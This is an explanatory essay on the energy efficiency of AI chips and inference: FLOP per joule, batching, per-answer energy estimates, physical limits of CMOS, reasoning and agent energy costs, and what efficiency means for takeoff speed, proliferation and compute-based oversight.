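# The energy efficiency of AI and what it means for takeoff speed and proliferation

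## What energy efficiency means for AI

The energy efficiency of an AI system is the amount of useful work it does per unit of energy. Efficiency has risen quickly as engineers have improved chips, models and software, but total energy consumption has risen too. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a running summary from a research group that tracks AI trends, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, while demand for computation grows faster. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the worldwide power draw of AI computing at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, even though a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes less energy than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

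People who study the risks of advanced AI care about these trends because of what could happen if the same chips and power yield more AI work. Progress might accelerate sharply, more groups might acquire dangerous systems, and governments that monitor chips and data centers might miss important developments. These arguments all rely on "efficiency", which can refer to several quantities that don't always rise or fall together.

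### Energy, power and computation

A joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is a rate of one joule per second. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules.

Confusing watts with joules can change a result a lot. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), which compares models and chips for use outside data centers, reports that newer chips raised accuracy per watt by a factor of 1.7 but accuracy per joule by a factor of 5.9. The gain per joule is larger because the newer chips also finish each query sooner, which accuracy per watt doesn't count.

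Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication or one addition. Dividing a chip's FLOP per second by its power in watts gives its FLOP per joule. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) introduced in late 2022, performs up to 989 trillion FLOP per second at a rated power of 700 watts, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025). That is about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule.

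AI systems use computation for training and inference. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training finds good values for them by running enormous quantities of data through the model and adjusting the parameters along the way. Inference means running the trained model. Ostrovsky gives around 10^26 FLOP for training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable at its date) and around 10^14 for a chatbot's reply, so one training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

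### Why answering many requests together saves energy

Language models process and generate text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. A model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill. It then generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. This slower phase, called decoding, accounts for most of the energy in ordinary use.

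In each decoding step, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory and does about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. Fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic, so when the chip serves a single user, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time but still draw power. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this static power, which a chip consumes whatever it is doing, from dynamic power, which rises with activity.

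Batching reduces the waste. The server collects requests from many users and moves all of them forward by one token at each step, which NVIDIA describes as spreading the memory demands of the parameters over the whole group. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested seven model configurations without batching, sending one request at a time to a server with eight H100s. Output fell 11-fold but power fell only 1.5-fold, so each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average, with a range from 2.9 to 18.5. The experiment covers one machine and the size of the effect varies widely by model, but batching clearly reduces the energy used per token.

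Two things limit the size of a batch. Users wait longer for each token as the batch grows, and each request needs its own memory to store intermediate results for all its tokens so far, so long answers leave room for fewer requests. On a single B200, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100, Chung and colleagues could run 512 ordinary chats at once with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). When the same model worked through hard science questions at length, only 128 requests fitted, and each token took about twice the energy.

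Batching also explains much of the disagreement among published figures. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a Microsoft study by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), found that widely cited estimates that assumed neither batching nor other standard serving techniques were 4 to 20 times too high.

### The energy of one answer

Five numbers determine how much energy an answer takes:

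energy per task = tokens × FLOP per token ÷ (peak operations per joule × utilization) × overhead

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that the work achieves. Overhead is the total energy needed to serve the answer, divided by the energy the AI chips alone use.

Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model in early 2025, can be used to estimate the energy needed for one answer. Many models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o activates 100 billion. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a token takes 200 billion FLOP, and an answer of 500 tokens (roughly 400 words) takes 10^14 FLOP. An H100 at its peak of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule would use 71 joules. At 10% utilization it would use about 714 joules, and multiplying by 1.7 for overhead brings the total to about 1,214 joules, or 0.34 Wh.

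The 10% utilization figure is the least certain of these inputs. Epoch AI inferred it from prices for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of known size. At full utilization, a million tokens would have cost about 22 cents in rented H100 time, but hosting companies charged $3.50 on average. Competition probably keeps their margins thin, so most of the gap should reflect chips running far below their peak. These prices imply utilization closer to 6%, and Epoch AI gives 10% as a rough figure.

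Still, the answer is roughly right. Oviedo and colleagues simulated large models on H100 servers and got a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of cases between 0.16 and 0.60. The formula assumes the chip draws its full rated power, but chips doing inference draw more like 70% of it, which would lower the example to 0.24 Wh. The formula also leaves out the energy used to read the prompt. That hardly matters for a typed question, but Epoch AI estimates that a 10,000-token document would raise the total to around 2.5 Wh.

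The overhead of 1.7 comes from Google's measurements of the machines that run its Gemini assistant. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips used 58% of that energy, ordinary processors and memory in the same machines 25%, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand 10%, and cooling and power conversion 8%. Total energy was therefore 1.72 times the energy used by the AI chips.

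Epoch AI estimates that a data center at peak load draws 2.44 times the power of its GPUs, a higher ratio than Google's. Servers draw 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, networking and other equipment multiplies this by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. Only about 40% of the power reaches the GPUs. The difference from Google is partly due to power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Google's fleet averages 1.09, while *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as a kind of industrial production, gives an industry average of about 1.56. Epoch AI also used the specifications of Nvidia systems at full load, while Google used meter readings from ordinary days. With a ratio of 2.44 instead of 1.7, the example answer takes 0.48 Wh.

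Neither ratio is the true one, and comparing two published figures requires knowing what each one includes. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centers, their figure fell from 0.24 Wh to 0.10 Wh.

The formula also helps to sort out what kind of progress a claim about efficiency refers to.

| Term | What improves it |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Models that reach a good answer in fewer steps |
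| FLOP per token | Smaller models of equal ability; models that activate fewer parameters |
| Peak operations per joule | New generations of chips; arithmetic on shorter numbers |
| Utilization | Larger batches, better scheduling, less traffic to and from memory |
| Overhead | Better cooling and power supply; fewer idle machines |

Algorithmic efficiency means using better methods and data to reach the same performance with less computation. It can reduce both tokens and FLOP per token, but the gains don't simply multiply, because a change that improves one term often worsens another. Chung and colleagues compared two Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters, one that used all of them for every token and one that used about 3 billion. The sparser model needed roughly a tenth of the FLOP per token, but its energy per token was lower only by a factor of 3.56. That is a saving of about 72%,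 compared with the 90% expected from the operation count alone. The difference is presumably because the sparser model still has to keep all its parameters in memory and the chip does less arithmetic per unit of data moved.

### Four ratios that share a name

Writers use "gain in efficiency" for an improvement in any of four measures, and one can improve while another gets worse. Operations per joule describes a chip. Energy per token also depends on the model and how it is served. Energy per task at fixed quality also accounts for the length of the answer and whether it is good enough. Price per task is what the customer pays.

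Getting more operations per joule does not always reduce energy per token. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers usually saves energy in large batches, because an H100 can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. But Chung and colleagues found that in batches of 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit versions used more energy per token in all seven of their comparisons, by a median of 30%, because converting between formats takes extra work and the chip was already underused.

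Energy per token can also mislead. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer 16 long prompts at once. When they raised the length of each answer from 10 tokens to 512, energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but the energy for the whole batch rose from 1.19 kilojoules to 5.93. An operator who reported only joules per token could claim a tenfold gain while using five times the electricity. A straight line through the two results suggests that about 1.1 kilojoules went to work done before writing the answers, mainly reading the prompts. Longer answers spread that fixed amount over more tokens.

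Whether a longer answer is worth the extra energy depends on how much it improves quality. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model a larger allowance of reasoning tokens. Energy per attempt rose 10.4-fold, but accuracy rose from 2% to 44%, so energy per correct answer fell by about half. With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, energy per attempt rose 25.4-fold and accuracy did not keep pace, so energy per correct answer rose by about two thirds. Energy per attempt rose in both cases, so we can tell them apart only by comparing energy use at a fixed quality.

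The price of AI depends much more on hardware than on energy. Epoch AI put the rent of an H100 at about $2 an hour. In that hour, at full power and with an overhead of 1.7, the chip accounts for about 1.2 kilowatt-hours, which cost 24 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Free electricity would cut the bill by about an eighth. Software that gets the same answer from half the chip time would halve both the rent and the energy, whereas better cooling would barely change the price. Posted prices also reflect profit margins, subsidies and differences in quality, so a tenfold fall in price is weak evidence for a tenfold fall in energy. *Position* notes that posted prices vary more than tenfold among major providers and declines to treat them as evidence of cost, which seems right.

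### Takeoff, proliferation and oversight

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the fast extreme, in which AI systems that do AI research compress years of advances into months or less. Efficiency might matter here because each improvement lets the same chips do more research, some of which leads to the next improvement. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the acceleration could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips only if efficiency and capability both rose fast enough. Efficiency here means work per unit of computation, so saving energy on cooling would not contribute unless electricity were in short supply.

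Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors, such as smaller companies, other states or criminal groups. A given capability costs less to obtain as the computation it requires falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the access effect. The same progress lets the richest developers reach higher capabilities with the money they already spend (the performance effect), so they can keep their lead even as capabilities spread.

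Compute-based oversight is regulation or verification that measures or controls chips, data centers or the computation used in training. Its practical appeal is that frontier training uses very large numbers of chips in buildings that outsiders can find. Epoch AI already maps such sites from satellite images and permits. Rising efficiency might weaken this oversight. A legal threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP would miss systems that reach the same ability with less computation, and a developer who needed fewer chips and less power would be harder to detect.

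## How much computation a joule buys

A modern microprocessor does roughly a quadrillion times more computation per joule than ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (2023). This trend is known as Koomey's law, after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, or 59% growth a year. Since 2000 they have doubled about every 2.7 years, or 29% a year.

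Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers AI chips, including GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). At that rate, operations per joule double roughly every two years. Epoch AI takes its chip data mainly from manufacturers' datasheets, so the trend describes peak performance.

An older Epoch estimate for GPUs gave a doubling time of 2.7 years. It was based on 32-bit arithmetic, which a GPU does in general-purpose circuits. The newer estimate is based on 16-bit arithmetic in matrix units, circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network needs. Between Nvidia's V100 of 2017, which had such units, and the B200 of 2024, peak speed in Epoch AI's data rose about 4-fold at 32 bits and about 18-fold in the 16-bit matrix units. A chip has the same power rating whichever circuits it uses, so efficiency also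 rose more than four times as much by the newer measure. The 40% figure is more relevant to AI because developers do most of their heavy computation in matrix units.

The energy efficiency of whole AI supercomputers has improved a little more slowly than that of the leading chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that it rose 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, measured at 16-bit precision and including the data center's power use. Networking and cooling probably explain part of the gap, since they don't improve at the same rate as AI chips.

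### The chips of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's recent chips keep up with the 40% trend only when they use shorter numbers. The table below divides peak speed by rated power for the H100, the GB200 (Blackwell generation) and Rubin. The power ratings for the two newer chips come from two analyses by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) and Chu, Patel and Nishball's *Vera Rubin* (2026). Rubin has two default power settings.

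| Chip | Rated power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | not supported |
| GB200 (2024) | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Rubin (2026), full power | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Rubin (2026), efficient setting | 1,800 W | up to 2.2 | up to 9.7 | up to 19.4 |

*Peak efficiency in trillions of FLOP per joule.*

Four years of 40% growth would multiply efficiency by 3.8. At 16 bits, Rubin is 1.2 times as efficient as the H100 at full power and at most 1.6 times as efficient at the efficient setting. At 8 bits, it is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient, which is still below the trend. The gain exceeds the trend only when each chip uses its shortest format, 8 bits on the H100 and 4 bits on Rubin, which makes Rubin 5.4 to 6.9 times as efficient.

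Nvidia partly chose this outcome. Chu and colleagues explain that Rubin's designers doubled the width of the matrix units for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones, because they expect most AI work to move to the shorter formats. But the B200, from the generation before Rubin, already showed the same tendency. SemiAnalysis calculated that it delivered only 14% more 16-bit performance per unit of silicon area than its predecessor, and that most of its advantage came from using more silicon and shorter numbers.

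Google's chips have kept closer to the trend. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance per watt rose 29.3-fold between 2017 and 2025. That figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the 2017 chip with 8-bit arithmetic on Ironwood, the 2025 chip. Ironwood is half as fast at 16 bits, so the like-for-like gain is about 14.7-fold, or 40% a year. Progress was very uneven. At 16 bits, performance per watt rose 6% between the 2021 and 2023 generations, then almost tripled with Ironwood. A flat generation or two at Nvidia is therefore weak evidence that the trend has ended.

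### Why shorter numbers save energy

The simplest circuit for multiplying two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so its size grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit multiplication therefore needs 16 times as many transistors as a 4-bit one. Moving a number takes energy in proportion to its length, so moving a 4-bit number takes a quarter of the energy of moving a 16-bit one. Actual chips mostly gain less from shorter numbers than the square rule implies. In the table, going from 16 bits to 4 multiplies efficiency by 4 on the GB200 and by almost 9 on Rubin.

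Formats with fewer bits are less precise. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, too few to cover the range of numbers in a model. Nvidia's 4-bit format compensates by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared scale factor. Google's engineers made a related choice in 2017, when they designed a 16-bit format that used more bits for a number's size and fewer for its exact digits, because they found that neural networks needed range more than precision.

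A 4-bit operation does less work than a 16-bit one, so switching to it improves efficiency only if the model performs as well. These gains are also limited, because moving from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings and only two more remain before each number is a single bit. Rubin already has a mode that stores each parameter as a 3-bit index into a small table of values, according to Ibarra, Shan and Nishball's *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (2026), although the chip then multiplies at 8 bits.

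### Peak efficiency and efficiency in use

Datasheet figures for matrix units are fairly accurate for the units themselves. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 96–99% of the theoretical peak on a B200 and concluded that the bottlenecks are memory traffic and the time it takes to start each piece of work.

Patel and Nishball used benchmark speeds and estimated power to calculate the energy needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on 128 H100s. With 16-bit numbers, each token took 3.63 joules, including data center overhead. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the system delivered about 0.29 trillion FLOP per joule, a fifth of the H100's peak. The chips ran at 54% of their peak speed, and most of the remaining loss was power used by other equipment and cooling. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak,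 but it reduced the energy per token by only a third. During 2024, better software raised 16-bit training speed on the same chips by 57%, a larger gain than a typical year of hardware progress.

A newer chip can be less energy-efficient than its predecessor on some workloads. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compared the B200 with its successor, the B300. On an image model with a few large matrix multiplications, the B300 processed 11% more images per joule. On ResNet-50, an older image model with many small operations, it processed only 7.6 images per joule, compared with 17.3 for the B200. The B300 drew only about half its rated power on ResNet-50 because it was idle between operations. Zand and colleagues suspect that immature software is the cause, but they couldn't rule out the delay in launching so many small operations.

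Rubin, by contrast, improves more in use than its 16-bit rating suggests. Ibarra and colleagues compared early results for Rubin running DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with their own measurements of the GB300, the best Blackwell system. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per joule at speeds up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about four times as many at 200. Faster memory probably explains much of the gain, since decoding depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The Rubin results are provisional because they came from a cloud company's test of a pre-production machine. Nvidia's advertised tenfold gain compares Rubin with an older Blackwell system running 2025 software.

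### Where the energy goes

At its peak, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each 16-bit operation. Ho and colleagues collected rough estimates of how much energy each individual step uses in a modern chip.

| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.0001–0.1 |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 0.15 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
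| Moving one bit off the chip | 1–10 |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5 |

By these figures, the arithmetic accounts for about a fifth of the 0.7 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic, so a chip can be efficient only if it uses each number many times after fetching it.

Almost all present chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which, when working, loses energy mainly by charging and discharging transistors and the wires between them. A transistor is a switch that turns on when electric charge is put on its control terminal, or gate. Wires also hold charge, which the chip must supply each time a signal changes from 0 to 1, and the stored energy becomes heat when the signal changes back. Transistors have shrunk much faster than wires have improved. The charge a wire holds per millimetre at a given voltage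 has barely changed in one or two decades, and wires now probably dissipate more energy than the transistors they connect.

Leakage is the current that passes through a transistor when it's supposed to be off. Ho and colleagues calculate that with the leakage typical of an older transistor design, the 80 billion transistors in an H100 would waste 520 watts, most of the chip's power budget. In the early 2000s, industry forecasters predicted that leakage would come to dominate chips' power use. Manufacturers avoided this in the 2010s with the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon and shuts off the current far better. With the leakage measured in one FinFET process, the same number of transistors would waste about a hundredth of a watt.

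### What produced the gains

Smaller transistors account for about half of the long-run improvement, on a logarithmic scale. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) compares two American supercomputers that each led the world ranking, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Efficiency rose about 41,600-fold over those 25 years. The energy needed to switch a minimal gate fell about 200-fold, and better design of the rest of the system contributed the remaining factor of about 208.

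Matrix units have been the most important design change in AI chips. The one in Google's 2017 chip was a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers. Each number passes from one multiplier to the next, so it is used in 128 multiplications before the chip has to fetch another. Ironwood's grids are 256 by 256, which doubles the reuse.

Matrix units can save energy even when they have to do more multiplications. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested a technique that splits each 32-bit number into three 16-bit pieces and multiplies every piece of one number by every piece of the other, which takes nine multiplications instead of one. For large matrices on a GB200, this was still about 40% more energy-efficient than using the chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits, because the matrix units finished in less than half the time.

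Engineers have also moved memory closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips in the same package as the processor, so data travel millimetres instead of centimetres. Memory on the processor is closer still, but it takes up a lot of silicon and has shrunk more slowly than logic. Since 2017, the peak 16-bit speed of Google's chips has risen 50-fold, while their on-chip memory has only quadrupled.

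### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. An AND gate, for example, turns two input bits into one output bit, and if the output is 0, the inputs cannot be recovered. An H100 uses as much energy on one 16-bit operation as erasing about 250 million bits would take at the Landauer limit. The human brain is also far above the limit.

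Conventional chips can't get close to the Landauer limit because they have to be reliable. Heat makes electrons move randomly, and the chance that one of them crosses an energy barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). For a barrier of 30 kT, that factor is about one in ten trillion. Ho and colleagues estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit. A single arithmetic operation takes even more energy because it switches many transistors.

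### A model of the ceiling

To estimate how efficient CMOS could become, Ho and colleagues added up the energy that transistors and wires must use for one operation:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches per FLOP) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire holds per volt. The estimate is for 4-bit operations, the lowest-energy operations that seemed useful for AI, and it gives each term a range of values that might be achievable at the limit.

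| Term | Range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wires per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The energy per switch ranges from about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues based their estimate of the number of switches on a 4-bit multiplier, which needs roughly 300 transistors. The lower figure is 30 switches, because only about a tenth of a circuit's transistors typically switch in a given cycle. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes that controlling the calculation increases the number of transistors tenfold and that all of them switch.

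The top of the capacitance range is the value for wires in current chips, and the bottom assumes a tenfold improvement that nobody has a clear way to achieve. The average wire length per transistor is now about 240 nanometres. It could shrink along with the transistors, and the shortest length assumes features only a few atoms across. The number of wires matches the number of switches, because each switching transistor has to charge at least one wire.

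Voltage matters most because the energy in the wires is proportional to its square. Lowering it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce that energy 49-fold. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings.

With a middle value for every term, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP, which would allow about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15. Their estimate is lower because in most combinations one of the two uses much more energy than the other, which raises the total. Dividing the estimate by 16, following the square rule for multiplication, gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, which is 207 times the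 efficiency of the H100. At that efficiency, the energy the whole world consumed in 2021 would be enough for about 10^35 FLOP, a billion times as much as a recent frontier training run.

One standard deviation in the estimate is a factor of five, so the room for improvement over the H100 could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The model includes the energy used by the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits but omits the long wires that lead to memory, which use a lot of energy today. An actual AI chip would therefore probably reach its limit sooner than the central estimate implies.

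### Why Sandia's estimate is so much lower

Frank and Edwards, of Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Texas at Dallas, think conventional CMOS can become only about ten times more energy-efficient. They started from the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which projects only a twofold improvement between 2022 and 2037. After that they expect perhaps another factor of four before random thermal motion causes too many errors.

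The main disagreement is about the energy of one signal. Frank and Edwards point out that a working logic gate contains several transistors, each of which may have several channels for current. The gate must also drive its wires and the inputs of the next gates. They put this overhead at 30 to 40 times the energy of a single channel, so on the roadmap the energy of a typical signal stops falling at about 2 × 10^-16 joules around 2030. A switch and its wire in the other model together use about 1.5 × 10^-17 joules, less than a tenth as much, even at the most pessimistic end of every range.

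Part of this gap comes from voltage, which the roadmap keeps near present levels and Ho and colleagues allow to fall to 0.1 volts. Frank and Edwards's own preliminary calculations suggest that, in chips that use very little power per unit of area, lower voltages could let conventional circuits do up to about 25 times more switching with the same power. But the transistors would switch much more slowly, so a chip would need far more of them to do the same work in the same time. AI companies spend much more on chips than on electricity, so at current prices the electricity saved would not justify the extra transistors.

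The two estimates also cover different things. Frank and Edwards's factor of ten applies to individual gates and leaves out better chip design, which contributed half of the progress between 1997 and 2022. Ho and colleagues include some of it. They calculate that an H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. If designers could remove all of that overhead, the tenfold gain in design would combine with the one in gates to give a factor of 100, well within the uncertainty of the higher estimate.

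Frank and Edwards seem to me more accurate about what the industry's current plans will deliver, and the slow growth of Nvidia's 16-bit efficiency since 2022 fits their view. I think the factor of 200 better describes what physics might permit if engineers solved several hard problems at once. Both estimates assume that circuits lose the energy stored in their charge as heat, and reversible and analog computing might exceed them.

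### How long the trend could last

At 40% a year, the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues give as their central estimate would take ln 207 ÷ ln 1.4, or about 16 years. Their baseline is the H100 of late 2022, so the trend would reach that estimate around 2038. One standard deviation in either direction moves the date to about 2033 or 2043. Frank and Edwards put the limit at a tenfold improvement over the technology of 2022, which would take about 7 years and arrive around 2029.

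These dates assume steady growth right up to the limit, which is unlikely because gains tend to get harder as a limit approaches. Nvidia's 16-bit efficiency has already grown much more slowly than 40% a year, so its chips have used up less of the possible improvement than they would have at that rate. The B300, at about 2.3 trillion FLOP per joule, could still improve by a factor of nearly 130 before reaching Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit. Measured at 4 bits, Rubin could improve by a factor of 240 to 310. That is more than the H100 could at 16 bits, because chips have so far gained less from shorter numbers than the square rule allows.

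## How much energy an answer of a given quality takes

Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in the energy AI needs for a given piece of work. In 2024 and 2025, the minimum energy an open-weight model needed to reach a given benchmark score probably fell about fivefold each year, and chips contributed a factor of about 1.4 to that. Most new models use more than the minimum for their level, though, and on average they use about as much energy per point of score as older ones. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from none to 1,000-fold, mostly because they hold different things fixed.

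### Ordinary answers, reasoning and agents

An ordinary chatbot answer takes about 0.3 Wh. Google's meter readings, Epoch AI's calculation from chip specifications and a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues in *Joule*, all described earlier, come close to that figure. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) also lists the 0.34 Wh that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave for an average ChatGPT query. Altman did not explain how OpenAI got this number, so it is weak evidence by itself.

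These figures are for short exchanges. To estimate the energy use of longer ones, Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and data center overhead for three open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters. When they raised the median answer length from 300 tokens to 5,000, the median energy per answer rose from 0.31 Wh to 3.91 Wh. The median for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 reached 10.6 Wh.

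The simulation's energy estimates are probably too low for very long answers. Its speed data stop at 4,000 output tokens, and it assumes that servers keep the same pace beyond that. Yang and Armour measured four reasoning models well past that point and found that the last tokens of a long run took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first ones. Long answers leave room in memory for fewer requests, so by the end the servers were running only 19–37% as many requests at once as at the start, but the GPUs still drew 78–94% of their initial power.

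Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many recent models let the user switch this on or off, so researchers can measure how much energy reasoning uses with everything else unchanged. Yang and Armour did this as part of a larger experiment on 86 open-weight models released between July 2024 and August 2026, with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters. They tested the models on seven benchmarks covering science, mathematics, coding, tool use and other skills. Their six machines ranged from a computer with a gaming GPU to a server with eight H100s. They kept each machine supplied with more requests than it could handle at once and measured only the GPUs' energy use.

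In 44 comparisons, switching reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points out of 100, though scores fell in eight comparisons. The benefit depended heavily on who made the model. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7.

Some of those losses come from the test's limit on answer length. Yang and Armour capped answers at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and counted an answer as wrong if it hit the cap before reaching a result. Reasoning raised the share of truncated answers from 3% to 17%, and the share was 25–62% in the four Qwen configurations that lost the most. With caps above 32,000 tokens, scores on a 2026 mathematics contest rose by 7 to 25 points, and energy use was 1.1 to 6.1 times as high. In the last doubling of the cap, each extra point took 1 Wh with one Nemotron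 model and 239 Wh with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The factor of 3.7 is therefore an average for answers of limited length. Without the limit, reasoning would use more energy and improve scores more.

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, calling a model repeatedly and using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in April 2026 that agentic tasks, reasoning and video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. Our World in Data gives the IEA's estimates as about 1.1 Wh for a standard request to an agent and about 50 Wh for one with reasoning, which is as much as about 160 ordinary answers. Both estimates count only GPU electricity and assume four to six model calls in a row. An agent that works on a program for hours makes far more calls, so it can use far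 more than 50 Wh.

Agents also process a lot of text. Our World in Data cites an Epoch AI estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 75,000 words of input, compared with 2.5 Wh for one with 7,500. Ten times the text takes 16 times the energy because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. Servers can save energy by storing the results of text they have already processed, and agents can search a file instead of reading all of it. Oviedo and colleagues expect such techniques to reduce energy use significantly, but they model the savings only in a limited way and leave tool use out of their estimates.

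A small share of queries with long answers can account for most of a service's energy use. In a simulation, total energy use more than doubles if a tenth of queries have answers of around 5,000 tokens.

### Equal scores, unequal energy

Models with the same score often differ more in energy use than models released a year apart. Yang and Armour compared 82 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. For 61 of them, another configuration on the same machine used less energy and scored at least as well. The lowest-energy alternative typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times less, depending on the machine. In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning scored 77.6, while Google's Gemma 4 26B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used a twenty-seventh of the energy.

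The spread is just as wide for a single hard task. Among the 29 configurations that solved at least 80% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh. Part of that difference comes from the machines, since the configuration that used the least energy ran on a workstation GPU and the one that used the most ran on eight H100s. But when Yang and Armour ran the same models on four different machines, the models ranked in almost exactly the same order on each, even though total energy varied fourfold between machines.

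Counting tokens is a poor substitute for measuring energy. Ranking configurations by token count put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Two Gemma models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy.

Because of this spread, estimates of progress over time can range from none, if the sample includes a few wasteful new models, to a great deal, if it includes only the best new ones.

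### Mixture-of-experts

An ordinary, or dense, language model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts. In each layer, a small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, so it does about 23 times less arithmetic than a dense model of the same size. A dense model of that size might well be more capable, in which case the saving at equal quality would be smaller.

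The energy saving is also smaller than the reduction in arithmetic because of batching. If each token uses a share *p* of the experts, chosen independently, a batch of *B* requests uses this share of them at each step:

share of experts fetched = 1 − (1 − p)^B

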